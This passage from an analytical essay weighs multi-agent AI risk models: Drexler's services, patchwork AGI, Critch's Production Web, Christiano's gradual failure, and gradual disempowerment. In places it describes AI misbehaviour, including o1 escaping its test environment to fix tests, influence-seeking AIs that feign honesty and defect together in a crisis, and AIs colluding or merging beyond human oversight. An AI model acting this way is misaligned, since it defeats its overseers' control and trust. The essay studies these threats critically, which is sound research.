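When a new task arises, an overseer has to combine the services. Ngo thinks this overseer would have to understand the world broadly and carry out long-term plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Drexler could propose splitting the overseer's job into bounded parts too, but this again raises the question of whether the divided version could compete.

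In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, raised a related problem. Suppose a planning service has a week to devise a cure for cancer. The deadline limits how long it plans but not what the plan contains, and the most effective plan might involve deceiving anyone who would stop it. Shah replied that dangerous steps in a plan should be easier to find and correct than dangerous goals inside a system, but could not say exactly why. His reply is plausible if officials read the plan before approving it, but being able to find dangerous steps offers little protection if someone connects the planner directly to the systems that carry out its plans.

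Wei Dai also questions Drexler's hope that responsible people will have time to build defences with superhuman services before anyone has a superhuman agent. If the services are that good, somebody could use them to build an agent almost immediately. Shah suggested that Drexler would not expect such an agent to be much more capable than the services around it. Wei Dai asked why, in that case, the report discusses special preparations against agents at such length. Shah's suggestion is reassuring only if the defenders have services as good as the attacker's and are already using them.

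### The services picture in 2026

*Framework for a Hypercapable World* cites recent developments as support for the model. Systems with many components now dominate, and much of the work is orchestration, which means dividing a job among models and tools. Drexler adds that "agentic" products mostly organise work on particular tasks rather than pursue goals of their own.

He is marking his own forecast here, but others describe the same trend. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, name the coding assistants Codex and Claude Code as early examples of AI that splits up tasks and coordinates the work. They also offer a theoretical reason to expect more of it. Suppose that tasks fall into K separate families, and that developers have N training examples. A single model has to learn in a space of D dimensions that covers every family, while each specialist needs at most d. Ignoring constants,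 the error of a team of specialists divided by the error of the single model is about

K × N^(1/D − 1/d).

With ten families, a million examples, D = 12 and d = 3, this comes to about 0.32, so the team's error is roughly a third of the single model's. The calculation assumes that the team always sends a task to the right specialist and that the single model cannot exploit the structure of the tasks. Large networks do learn such structure, and Ngo's objection was that many tasks do not separate cleanly. The result therefore supports specialising where tasks divide well, but it does not show how many tasks do.

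Long-running agents are harder to fit into Drexler's picture. In late 2025, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models were limited to software tasks that take a person under three hours. Leading agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Such a task still has an end, so it can count as a service. But as tasks get longer, the agent sets more intermediate goals for itself and people review fewer of its decisions.

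A bounded task does not always produce bounded behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a case in which OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The task was about as narrow as Drexler's account calls for, but the model still crossed a boundary to finish it. This is far from seizing power, and *Framework for a Hypercapable World* classes similar failures as engineering and governance problems that greater capability does not make inevitable. Still, narrowing the task was not enough to contain the model, so developers also have to enforce the boundary from outside. Drexler's account describes the structure of current products well, but it is less accurate about how tightly people control the way systems carry out each task.

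### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues name Drexler's model as a forerunner of their patchwork hypothesis, in which general capability first appears across a network of agents that are not general individually. Their example is a financial report that no agent in the group could produce alone. One agent takes the request and has a second find news and company filings. A third extracts the figures, a fourth writes code to analyse the trends, and the first assembles the report.

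They expect networks like this to grow because the most advanced models cost too much for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper specialists. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent let agents find tools and pass work to one another. The network will stay sparse if connecting agents remains expensive, but if the cost falls to almost nothing, it could become more complex faster than people develop safeguards for it.

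A patchwork differs from CAIS mainly in that nobody has to design the whole. In the satellite project, officials set the aim and choose the plan, whereas a patchwork could form as agents trade skills, perhaps without any central coordinator. The agents could even set the objectives and hire humans for physical work or narrow expert tasks.

The two accounts also differ on whether a group can have goals. Drexler thinks it is a mistake to treat a collection of services as one agent by default, while Tomašev and colleagues hold that a group of agents may have motives that its members lack, as corporations can. They add that many of the agents may be copies of one base model, which would help them work together. Such copying would also weaken Drexler's safeguards, since a critic that is a copy of the planner may well miss the flaws the planner missed.

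The financial example shows that agents can pool their skills, but a group that writes good reports is still far from one that can do anything people do. The hypothesis also depends on no single model becoming general first, which becomes less certain as individual models improve.

If a patchwork reached general capability, people might not notice. A company can test a single model before releasing it, but a network of agents has no release date, and every agent could pass its own tests. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring whole networks for two signs. One is that groups of agents routinely solve problems that no member could solve alone, across many fields. The other is that agents form stable clusters, exchanging large amounts of information and working together from one task to the next.

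## Robust agent-agnostic processes: competition as the cause

Tomašev and colleagues worry about what a group of agents might become able to do together, whereas *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* concerns the danger that competition pushes every member of a group towards a result none of them chose. Critch calls the pattern behind such a result a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP.

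Critch's everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if something distracts one person, the others keep going and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is in front chooses the route, and people can swap places without changing where the group ends up.

The example also suggests why such processes are hard to stop one agent at a time. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to keep one friend away from the restaurant. Critch thinks some routes to human extinction could be similar, and that aligning or shutting down one company's AI might be harder than changing the conditions under which all the companies compete.

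Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the concept, explains in a comment (as tkgilbert) that a process is agent-agnostic if roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the major decisions better than the identities of particular firms do. An analyst would ask whether there are monopolies, unions or captured regulators before asking what any one firm intends.

### The Production Web

Critch's main example is the story of the automated companies, which he calls the Production Web. It has five stages:

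1. Software firms sell "management assistants" that analyse a company's cash flow and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon let the software direct their staff, and companies without it fall behind.
2. The most automated companies negotiate fastest and trade more and more with each other. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities join manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they need nothing from companies outside the web.
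3. One company develops an engineering assistant, which can also improve the management software. Within a few years, machines replace the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers retire on generous terms.
4. The companies tire of waiting for human-run banks and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Goods are so cheap that nobody can show the harm to consumers that antitrust law looks for.
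5. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time people agree that the companies must stop, their facilities are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The companies go on to use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

Critch and Russell (2023) retell the story in *TASRA* and trace the danger to the closed loop of production and consumption. Once the companies can supply and sell to one another, they have no commercial reason to protect people. Even in the paper's best ending, people manage to shut the companies down but then face decades of economic disruption and possibly famine.

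Critch's original post tells the story in three slow versions, which differ in who does what:

| | Version 1a | Version 1b | Version 1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs automated first | Management | Engineering | Management |
| Banks | Companies abandon them for digital currencies | As in 1a | Some automate and keep the companies' business |
| Governments | Cannot follow what the companies do | As in 1a | Demand detailed reports, until competition between countries weakens the rules |
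| Outcome | People lose control and then die out | The same | The same |

Version 1c is the most interesting because the institutions adapt and still fail. Countries with loose rules attract the companies and see their economies boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. When some people ask for a shutdown, governments find they could enforce one only by fighting a civil war.

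These versions illustrate what robustness would look like but are not evidence for it, since Critch wrote all three and gave them the same ending. The case for robustness depends on the mechanism that is supposed to produce that ending.

### The control loop

Critch suggests that a robust process probably has a control loop that corrects deviations, much as a thermostat does. In the Production Web, a company that automates less than its rivals becomes slower and more expensive. It loses business until it copies them or closes, so one company's restraint does not change the trend toward automation.

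*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows mathematically how companies could keep automating even if they all foresaw the harm. In the model, a company that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but the worker then spends less, which reduces the sales of every company in the sector.

Suppose a worker at one of ten equal companies in a sector costs $100 a day, and an AI can do the same job for $80. The company saves $20 a day by switching, but the worker then spends $35 a day less on the sector's goods. Split equally, that loss is $3.50 per company, so the company that switched is $16.50 better off. But if all ten companies replace one worker each, every company saves $20, loses $35 in sales and ends up $15 worse off.

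Each company gains by automating, no matter what the others do. A voluntary agreement to hold back would fail because every member would profit by breaking it. A monopolist would bear the full $35 itself, so it would keep the worker.

In general, let s be the saving per job, ℓ the spending lost per job and N the number of companies. A further quantity, k, measures how quickly jobs become harder to automate as a company works through them. As long as the results lie between 0 and 1,

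share of jobs each company automates = (s − ℓ/N)/k

share that would maximise joint profits = (s − ℓ)/k

gap between them = ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k.

Suppose the AI now costs $30, so that s is $70, while ℓ is still $35 and k is $100. A monopolist would automate 35% of its jobs, each of two rivals 52.5%, and each of ten rivals 66.5%. As the number of rivals grows, the share approaches 70%, twice what would be best for the companies themselves.

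The model supports Critch's claim that competition can stop companies from avoiding a harm they foresee, but the harm is different. Companies in the model suffer because they still need human customers, whereas the Production Web becomes dangerous when its companies no longer need them. The basic model also has a fixed number of identical companies that choose only once, so it shows why companies would want to automate but not how competition drives out those that don't.

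Gilbert thinks disaster is most likely to come from market failures that may require new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms. But in this model, breaking up large firms would make over-automation worse, because each smaller firm would bear less of the loss it causes.

### The Flash War

Critch also tells stories in which events move quickly. In one, the Flash War, countries A and B each build AI systems to monitor the other's weapons and deter an attack. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically with full force, and a malfunction in A's system starts a war that kills everyone. In the other, people make the final decision, but they have public orders to retaliate if they perceive an attack, and the malfunction makes them perceive one. The result is the same because their orders leave them little more discretion than a machine.

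Critch accepts that more reliable detectors would make such a war less likely, but the malfunction is catastrophic only because each country deters huge threats with huge threats of its own. The Flash War is less robust than the Production Web in one respect, because nothing pushes the countries back towards war if the malfunction never happens. The stand-off itself is robust, and it makes any serious malfunction dangerous.

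The 2010 "flash crash" is a small real-world example. Critch and Russell describe how trading algorithms from many companies interacted in a way that wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. No single company was responsible. People were able to reverse the damage, which they fail to do in Critch's stories.

### Two explanations of the same disaster

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) had already drawn a distinction like Critch's between agent-focused explanations, which cite the agents involved, and agent-agnostic ones, which cite the pressure on them. They noted that analysts usually sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents, and that both categories focus on one person who could have prevented the harm, such as a criminal or a careless engineer. They proposed a structural perspective for situations where changing one agent's behaviour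 would barely change the risk. They write that it may be more useful to ask why a slope became steep enough for an avalanche than what set the avalanche off.

Their account of a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car shows how the two explanations fit together. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Later investigations found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. More cautious engineers might have left the brake on. Reducing the pressure might have had the same effect, and would also have influenced anyone who replaced those engineers.

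Critch draws two complementary remedies from these explanations: changing what AIs want and easing the competition between companies. The second, which would include more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other, is still vague. Critch concedes that researchers have yet to work out what level of competition is tolerable in a given industry, or what would convince companies that a new arrangement was more cooperative.

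Some readers think this emphasis is mistaken. One commenter called the post a distraction, arguing that the biggest problems do involve agency. Others dispute that the stories could happen if each AI served its owner.

### Moloch and the ascended economy

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander explored the same pattern earlier. His 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch" asks who keeps a system going if everyone hates it. Alexander's answer is Moloch, an ancient god he uses as a symbol for incentives that nobody controls.

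Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) applies this kind of thinking to automated business by imagining a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, and the customers want to drive their children to soccer practice. For sound commercial reasons, the company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots. An automated investment fund takes over the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies, in an economy that keeps growing but no longer serves anyone.

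Alexander doubts that anybody would build such an economy on purpose, because nobody has a reason to pay for a loop of companies that serves no one. The earliest companies sell to people, later ones sell to those companies, and every chain of shareholders seems to end with a person.

But a loop could form by accident. If one company turned steel into mining robots and another used mining robots to produce steel, the two could trade indefinitely even if nobody else wanted either product. Alexander cites a small real example in which two bidding algorithms drove the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million.

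The original purpose could also fade over many layers of companies, each serving the one before it slightly imperfectly. If each of 100 layers preserved 99% of the purpose it received, the last would preserve about 37% of the original. The Production Web depends on a similar failure, which Critch locates in the companies' goals. Developers tuned those goals for productive business practices during the early software boom, and nobody can easily read them.

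### Would markets be efficient enough?

A commenter who greatly admired Critch's post noticed that nearly all its stories assume that a large part of the economy always can, and does, make the most efficient change. In reality, big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can rebel. The commenter expected that more detailed stories could deal with most of these factors.

In *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a broader form of this objection. He argues that people who expect competition to destroy everything of value are treating it as nearly perfect. Alexander had imagined coffee growers discovering a pesticide that raises their yield but makes customers sick, and that regulators have not yet caught up with. Mowshowitz replies that poisons do not keep turning up in coffee.

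Slack in the market would mainly give people more time to respond. Suppose automated companies start with 1% of sales, and the ratio of their sales to everyone else's grows by 20% a year. They would reach 99% in about 50 years, or in about 460 years if the ratio grew by only 2% a year. Imitation would shorten both periods, but a small advantage could still leave people decades to respond. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, slack corresponds to a higher k. Doubling k halves the gap, though better AI may well make jobs easier to automate, which would reduce k again.

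Regulation could break the loop, because a rule that binds every company removes the penalty for restraint. In the ten-company example, a tax of $31.50 per automated job would make each company bear the losses it causes the other nine, so none would replace the $100 worker with the $80 AI. Critch and Russell point to food safety as a precedent, where regulators can require tests for traces of lead that a diner cannot detect.

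National rules are weaker against companies that can move, as version 1c illustrates. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that no higher authority can impose a common rule on countries, but that rival countries have sometimes agreed on one anyway, as in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

Customer backlash is most likely to work early on, while people can see the harm and companies still need their money. Both conditions weaken as the Production Web grows. In the fastest version of the story, automated organisations build 100,000 free houses a day and give many existing homeowners cars and yachts so they will not press for regulation. Few people want to rebel at that point, and a boycott would not hurt a steel company that sells only to robot makers.

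## Gradual failure: losing influence without a takeover

The automated companies in Critch's story become dangerous once they can operate without people. Kulveit and colleagues apply this idea to culture and government as well as business. Christiano's older account of gradual failure starts instead from the observation that machine learning suits some goals much better than others.

### Getting what can be measured

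Part I of *What failure looks like* opens by contrasting goals that are easy to measure with goals that are not. Persuading a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice is easier than helping him decide whether he should, because a persuader can try many messages and keep the ones that work, while no quick test shows whether the help was any good. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crimes than actual crimes, and to increase wealth on paper than real control over resources.

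People already chase easy measures. Machine learning widens the gap because it can search through far more strategies, including those that improve the measure and nothing else. Suppose a police force wants fewer complaints, and one strategy in 10,000 works by hiding complaints, which lowers the count more than any honest strategy could. The chance of finding at least one such strategy in n random tries is

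1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n.

Suppose one in 10,000 strategies for lowering the number of recorded complaints works by hiding them. An official who tries ten strategies has a 0.1% chance of finding one that hides complaints, while a system that tries 100,000 is almost certain to find one. If the system's only goal is a low count, it will then hide the complaints.

Christiano expects the same thing to happen in many institutions. Companies increasingly profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors own ever more valuable shares, but their advisers only make them feel that their money is having an effect. For a while people notice these problems and correct the measures. Eventually the corrections become too complicated for human reasoning, so people hand that job to AI as well, which must again be given a measurable goal. Because people do get richer for a time, even experts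 disagree about whether anything has gone wrong.

The systems in Part I are agents, although readers sometimes take them for narrow tools. They run companies and police forces, adapt their plans to reach their goals, and collectively oppose large-scale reform. Unlike the classic maximiser, they pursue roughly the goals people gave them, and none is trying to seize control.

One commenter expected people to solve Part I by default, because AI could also strengthen human reasoning. That would help a great deal, but better reasoning is itself hard to measure, so developers would find it much easier to train an adviser that makes people feel wiser than one that improves their judgment.

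### When the systems want influence

Part II adds systems that seek influence for their own purposes. Training keeps whatever performs well, and such a system would perform well because people give more work to systems that get good results. Its scores therefore look the same as those of a system whose only goal is to do the job. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers, but finds it very plausible that it would do so by default. He sees some reason for hope in the fact that training changes systems gradually, so they might acquire the right goal before they are sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to be a useful strategy.

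Testing could make matters worse, because if developers give more power to systems that seem honest, the best way for a system to gain power is to seem honest. People would also need AI to monitor systems that can outthink humans, and the monitors might be influence-seekers too.

At first these systems behave well, apart from an occasional scandal such as an automated company disappearing with its customers' money. Their incentives change once society depends on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack then gives them an opportunity to gain more by taking control than by continuing to cooperate.

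The failures are dangerous because they are correlated. If ten essential systems each had an independent 1% chance of failing in a given week, the chance of all ten failing in the same week would be 1 in 10^20. But if the same crisis gives all ten a reason to defect, the chance of them failing together is roughly the chance of the crisis.

Part II is much closer than Part I to the classic argument, because it relies on instrumental convergence and ends with AI in control by force or the threat of it. Christiano wrote in the comments that Part II "really is more like Terminator", and agreed that robot armies are an important part. People might lose without a battle, though, if generals found that their automated forces ignored orders. The main difference from the classic argument is that no single system needs a decisive advantage beforehand.

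He also suggested that Part I could be short, with perhaps a year between the loss of control and a takeover by robots, depending on how early things went wrong. In this account, "gradual" describes how control slips away, and people may not have decades to respond.

Another commenter doubted that the systems would defect together, because those with the most influence have the most to lose from a catastrophe and might police one another. The commenter compared this to all the world's leaders launching coups on the same day, which is possible but not likely. A reply pointed to China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders set themselves up as rulers without any strong agreement among them. Defection can therefore spread without a joint plan. But the commanders took over as central authority was collapsing, so the objection is still reasonable while institutions are working.

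### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not require AI systems that seek influence. Robert Wiblin (2025) interviewed co-author David Duvenaud about the argument on a podcast, and the interview's introduction describes people losing control even if every AI does exactly what it is told.

On this argument, people influence large institutions in two ways. They have explicit control when they vote or choose what to buy, and implicit control because institutions need them. A government that lets its population starve loses taxpayers and soldiers, and a company that treats its staff badly enough loses them to a competitor. These needs restrain even institutions that care little about anyone's welfare. AI removes this restraint by giving institutions a substitute for people.

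| Area | What it needs from people | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour, management and spending | Companies produce goods and make decisions with fewer people, and wages shrink as a share of income |
| Culture | Writers, artists, teachers and audiences | AI makes much of what people read and watch, and AIs increasingly communicate with one another |
| State | Taxes, soldiers and officials | Automated companies provide revenue, machines provide security, and AI helps to write and apply the law |

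Managers and officials reduce human involvement because their rivals do, so no one has to plan the loss of influence. The same competitive loop drives Critch's automated companies.

The effect on culture is the least obvious. In the past, a belief that stopped its followers from working or feeding themselves tended to disappear, because the groups that held it became poor or died out. If machines do the work, a group can stay rich while its beliefs grow steadily more harmful to its members. The researcher Tom Davidson, who doubts much of the rest of the argument, praises this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He adds that people would still choose which culture to consume, and would probably copy those who were visibly flourishing.

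### A state that can do without its workers

An invented country shows how the state's incentives could change. National income is 100 units, of which wages make up 60. The government taxes all income at 30%, so it collects 30 units, and it spends 8 of them on schools and clinics. Without that spending, wages would fall by half. The spending pays for itself if

tax rate × wages preserved > cost.

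Here the left side is 0.3 × 30 = 9, which is more than 8, so even a ruler who didn't care about the public would keep the schools and clinics open.

Now suppose that AI raises national income to 300 units while wages fall to 15. The government collects 90 units, but only 4.5 of them come from wages. If closing the schools and clinics would again halve wages, the spending now preserves 0.3 × 7.5 = 2.25 units of revenue. The ruler would be 5.75 units better off if it stopped the spending.

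The country can also afford the spending more easily, because it now takes 9% of revenue, down from 27%. A government that answers to its citizens could double or triple it, so the outcome depends on whether people keep their political power when they lose their economic importance. The evidence from states that live on oil revenue is mixed. Many of them allow their citizens little say, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has put much of the income into a public fund.

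Kulveit and colleagues worry that citizens would lose political power too. A strike achieves little when machines do the work, and a government with automated security forces need not fear that its soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. The government in the example would therefore have to stay accountable after its citizens had lost two of their traditional ways of putting pressure on it.

### How the pressures spread

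The economy, culture and the state normally correct one another. Governments regulate companies, journalists expose officials, and voters replace governments that ignore them. In the invented country, over 90% of government revenue comes from sources other than wages. If a few AI companies provide most of this money, the government will be reluctant to restrict them. The companies can spend profits on lobbying and on media that present automation as natural and desirable. Voters who get their news from those media may then ask for less regulation. Meanwhile, people without wages depend more on the state, which has less reason to listen to them.

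This makes partial remedies hard to sustain. A law that reserved certain jobs for people would protect some wages, but it would put the country that passed it at a disadvantage, as the strict rules do in Critch's story.

Davidson finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing because people own capital. In the invented country, the 285 out of 300 units of income that are not wages still go to whoever owns the companies and machines. If AIs started to earn their own money, governments could tax it heavily. Losing wages would therefore concentrate wealth among a small group, but not take it away from humanity as a whole. Likewise, in politics, those with formal power over the state would keep it.

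The phrase "gradual disempowerment" tends to merge the claim that most people would lose influence with the claim that everyone would, and this objection separates them. The first claim is much easier to defend, and it is worrying enough for someone who owns no capital. Davidson guesses that a world in which developers solve the technical problem of alignment but all humans still lose power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

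### Accumulating damage

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls the usual view, in which a superintelligence causes a sudden catastrophe, the decisive hypothesis. She proposes an alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover.

The decisive hypothesis assumes that one system reaches into almost every part of society, and that each gain makes it harder to stop. The accumulative hypothesis assumes that many AI systems each damage a few areas, and that the damage spreads through the connections between them.

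Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, AI has helped people make biological weapons, and states watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust any source of information cannot agree on a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

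In her account the economy and the state break down, whereas in that of Kulveit and colleagues they could go on working very efficiently while people lost their say in them. Criminals and governments also do much of the damage in 2040 by misusing AI, but ordinary competition is enough to drive gradual disempowerment. The blackout resembles the crisis in Christiano's Part II, except that there are no influence-seeking AIs to take advantage of it.

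The accumulative hypothesis is attractive partly because it connects two groups of researchers who have often worked apart. Those who study surveillance, misinformation and job losses usually treat them as social harms, distinct from threats to human survival. If Kasirzadeh is right, these harms could accumulate into such a threat.

She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks travel quickly, but weaker evidence that they are permanent, since most economies recovered.

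Recovery matters more than the number of disruptions. Suppose a society can survive any shock of up to 100 units. Each year's disruptions reduce this limit by 5, and repairs restore 3. After 30 years the limit is 40, so a shock of 50, which the society could once have survived, causes a collapse. But if repairs restored 5 units a year, the limit would never fall. The hypothesis therefore must explain why people would fail to keep up with the damage.

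### Would people resist?

Petr Jedlička similarly argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues contain only feedback that makes the problem worse, and treat the public as onlookers. New technology has often met organised resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects opposition to grow, because AI threatens skilled professionals who may be better at organising than earlier workers were.

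Jedlička also doubts that AI would spread evenly. The United States, China and the European Union have different laws and institutions, so one region might restrict a use of AI that another encourages. Society could also change suddenly before a technological breakthrough arrives, because people expect it, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity". If enough voters believed that AI was about to escape human control, they might stop its development and so prevent the escape they had expected.

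The criticism is strongest against the idea of a smooth slide. It is less fair to suggest that the accounts contain no conflict, because Kasirzadeh's scenario includes riots and wars, although these only speed up the collapse and never force a change of course. Christiano expects popular movements for reform, but thinks they will be badly directed and that countries which slow down will fall behind economically and militarily. Regional differences would therefore help only if the cautious regions could remain secure and reasonably prosperous.

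Resistance can also fail. The Luddites did not stop the power loom, and Jedlička accepts that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order. Kulveit and colleagues say little about revolt, beyond assuming that AI-enhanced security forces would contain it. If they are right, resistance would have to come early, while companies still need people, like a customer boycott in Critch's story. Jedlička allows that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them.

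### Would AI advisers give a warning?

Critics also say the gradual accounts are vague about how each step leads to the next. Davidson asks how the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the leading AI companies would lose power. If their AIs were aligned, Davidson argues, they could ask a truthful and extremely capable adviser where current policies were leading. Since there are few of them and they deal with one another repeatedly, they should be able to agree on limits to competition. Because the process is gradual, people could also study the problem as it developed and use better AI to solve it.

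He questions whether the situation could last. If AIs were fairly well aligned, millions of them could work on improving alignment, and each improvement would help with the next. If they were badly misaligned, they might sabotage that work, and the problem would again be the familiar one of power-seeking AI. A gradual failure requires AIs to stay between these two levels of alignment for years.

Defenders of the gradual accounts reply that leaders have less freedom than their titles suggest, since a chief executive who ignores profits or a president who ignores military rivals may soon lose the job. They add that developers may also fail to build the adviser that Davidson imagines. AIs could become superhuman at engineering and finance while their judgement of long-term policy lagged behind, because there is no quick feedback on whether a policy will serve people well in 30 years. Researchers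 could test this by comparing how well widely used AIs forecast the social effects of policies with how well they perform on other tasks.

Davidson gives another reply to his own argument, one he found more convincing than he had expected. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt the leading companies' models for different customers. Using somewhat misaligned AI brings a competitive advantage, and people adopt beliefs that justify using it. They come to prefer AIs that play down the long-term danger, so companies sell AIs that do this. A few firms still offer truthful advisers, but most people treat the warnings as an insult and dismiss studies showing that their own AIs are less reliable. Those who take the warnings seriously start fewer AI companies and control a shrinking share of the economy.

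In this version, the warning exists but people ignore it. That is plausible for a large public with many products to choose from, but less plausible for a president, who has strong reason to want accurate intelligence about threats to the presidency. The adviser argument is therefore stronger for people in power than for everyone else.

Losing influence also might not be so bad. Davidson points out that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that handing decisions to well-aligned AIs could produce better results by human standards. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice benefits from giving up some decisions, but can usually change doctors. A society that had automated its government, its army and most of its economy might find it much harder to replace its AIs. It would need to be right that they were well aligned before it gave up the means to replace them.

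## Can a group of AIs be treated as one maximiser?

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that it makes no real difference whether one AI or a group of AIs acts against humanity, the single-maximiser model still applies in a world with many AIs, because an analyst can treat them as one agent with one utility function. The main argument for treating them this way comes from bargaining theory, and it depends on whether the AIs can make and enforce agreements with one another.

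### Efficient deals and weighted sums

Suppose several AIs, each with its own utility function, can make unbreakable agreements. They have no reason to accept a deal if another would be better for all of them. A deal with no such alternative is Pareto-efficient.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties who build a machine to act for them both. He proves that a policy for the machine is efficient if and only if it maximises

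w₁ × EU₁ + w₂ × EU₂

for some weights w₁ and w₂ that are zero or more and add up to 1. EU₁ and EU₂ are the policy's expected utilities for the two parties. The result extends to any number of parties.

The proof assumes that the parties can choose between policies at random. Suppose two AIs have three possible deals, worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) to them. If they can't randomise, the third deal is efficient, because neither of the others is better for both AIs. But it doesn't maximise any weighted sum of their payoffs. With weights that add up to 1, it always scores 4, and one of the other deals always scores at least 5. If the AIs can toss a coin between the first two deals, each expects 5, so the third deal is no longer efficient.

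With lotteries, any mixture of two options is also an option, so the set of options is convex. Any efficient point lies on the edge of this set, and one can draw a straight line through it that leaves the whole set on one side. The slope of that line gives the weights.

A group that always reached efficient deals would therefore act like a single maximiser whose utility function combines those of its members, at least if the members agreed about the facts. The theorem does not determine how much weight each member gets. As Critch notes, a policy that serves one party and ignores the other is efficient, with weights of 1 and 0, but two nations would be unlikely to agree to it. Each party will want at least as much as it could get without a deal, and may exaggerate how much that is. Such bluffing can prevent an agreement that would have helped everyone.

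### Merging instead of trading

In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compares cooperation between two AIs with cooperation between two companies. Companies that trade have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because neither knows everything the other knows. A merger avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep everyone in the larger company working for its owners. Dai suggests that merging could be much more attractive to AIs than to companies, since AIs could create a third AI to pursue their combined goals.

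The AIs could do this in stages. They would negotiate the new AI's utility function, build the new AI where both could watch, and transfer their resources to it a little at a time, so that neither could gain much by cheating at any point. Then they would shut themselves down.

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai concluded that AIs that could merge would have no reason of their own to maintain laws that protected people, because they would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. This would weaken the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that people could live safely among far more capable robots, much as retired people live in a foreign country, if the robots kept the peace with humans and with one another under the same laws. Dai also concluded that some safety measures could put an AI at a disadvantage. An AI that lets people shut it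 down or change it probably could not merge with one that doesn't, and so might lose out to AIs that can merge freely.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument in *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, another supplement to their book. They are unsure whether there will be several comparable superintelligences. If there are, they expect the AIs to be able to inspect one another's minds, or redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy. Humans could not join in, because they could not tell an honest design for a jointly built AI from one that would cheat them. Two AIs could respect each other's property and still take everything people own. Neither would consider the other a thief for doing so, just as people don't consider a farmer a thief for taking a hen's eggs.

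Human welfare would influence the AIs' deal only if people had enough bargaining power to earn a weight in the sum, or if some of the AIs cared about people. Adding more AIs would not by itself help people. In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, Yudkowsky and Soares allow that if developers knew how to make one AI in ten good, building a great many AIs might win humanity perhaps a tenth of the universe.

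This argument assumes that AIs can verify one another's intentions better than their owners can. But each company has full access to its own models and keeps their workings secret from rivals, so owners might learn to check their AIs reliably before AIs from different companies learn to check each other. The ability to coordinate also comes in degrees, and people may have to decide how much authority to give AIs when AIs are only somewhat better than humans at making deals and far from able to merge.

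### One hundred well-meaning AIs

Without enforceable agreements, a group of maximisers can behave quite unlike a maximiser. Imagine 100 AIs that care mostly about people. Each has the utility function

U = 0.9H + 0.1R,

where H is human welfare, which starts at 100, and R is the AI's own stock of resources, which starts at 0. Each AI can seize resources once. This adds 10 to its own R and takes 1 from H, so its utility changes by

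(0.1 × 10) − (0.9 × 1) = +0.1.

Each AI gains by seizing, whatever the others do.

| AIs that seize | Human welfare | Utility of an AI that seizes | Utility of an AI that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 90 |
| 1 | 99 | 90.1 | 89.1 |
| 50 | 50 | 46 | 45 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | – |

When all the AIs seize, human welfare falls to zero and each AI's utility falls from 90 to 1. Maximising a weighted sum of their utilities cannot explain this result, because if the weights add up to 1, the sum is 1 when all the AIs seize and 90 when none does. An analyst who treated the group as one maximiser of its members' average utility would predict that people would be perfectly safe.

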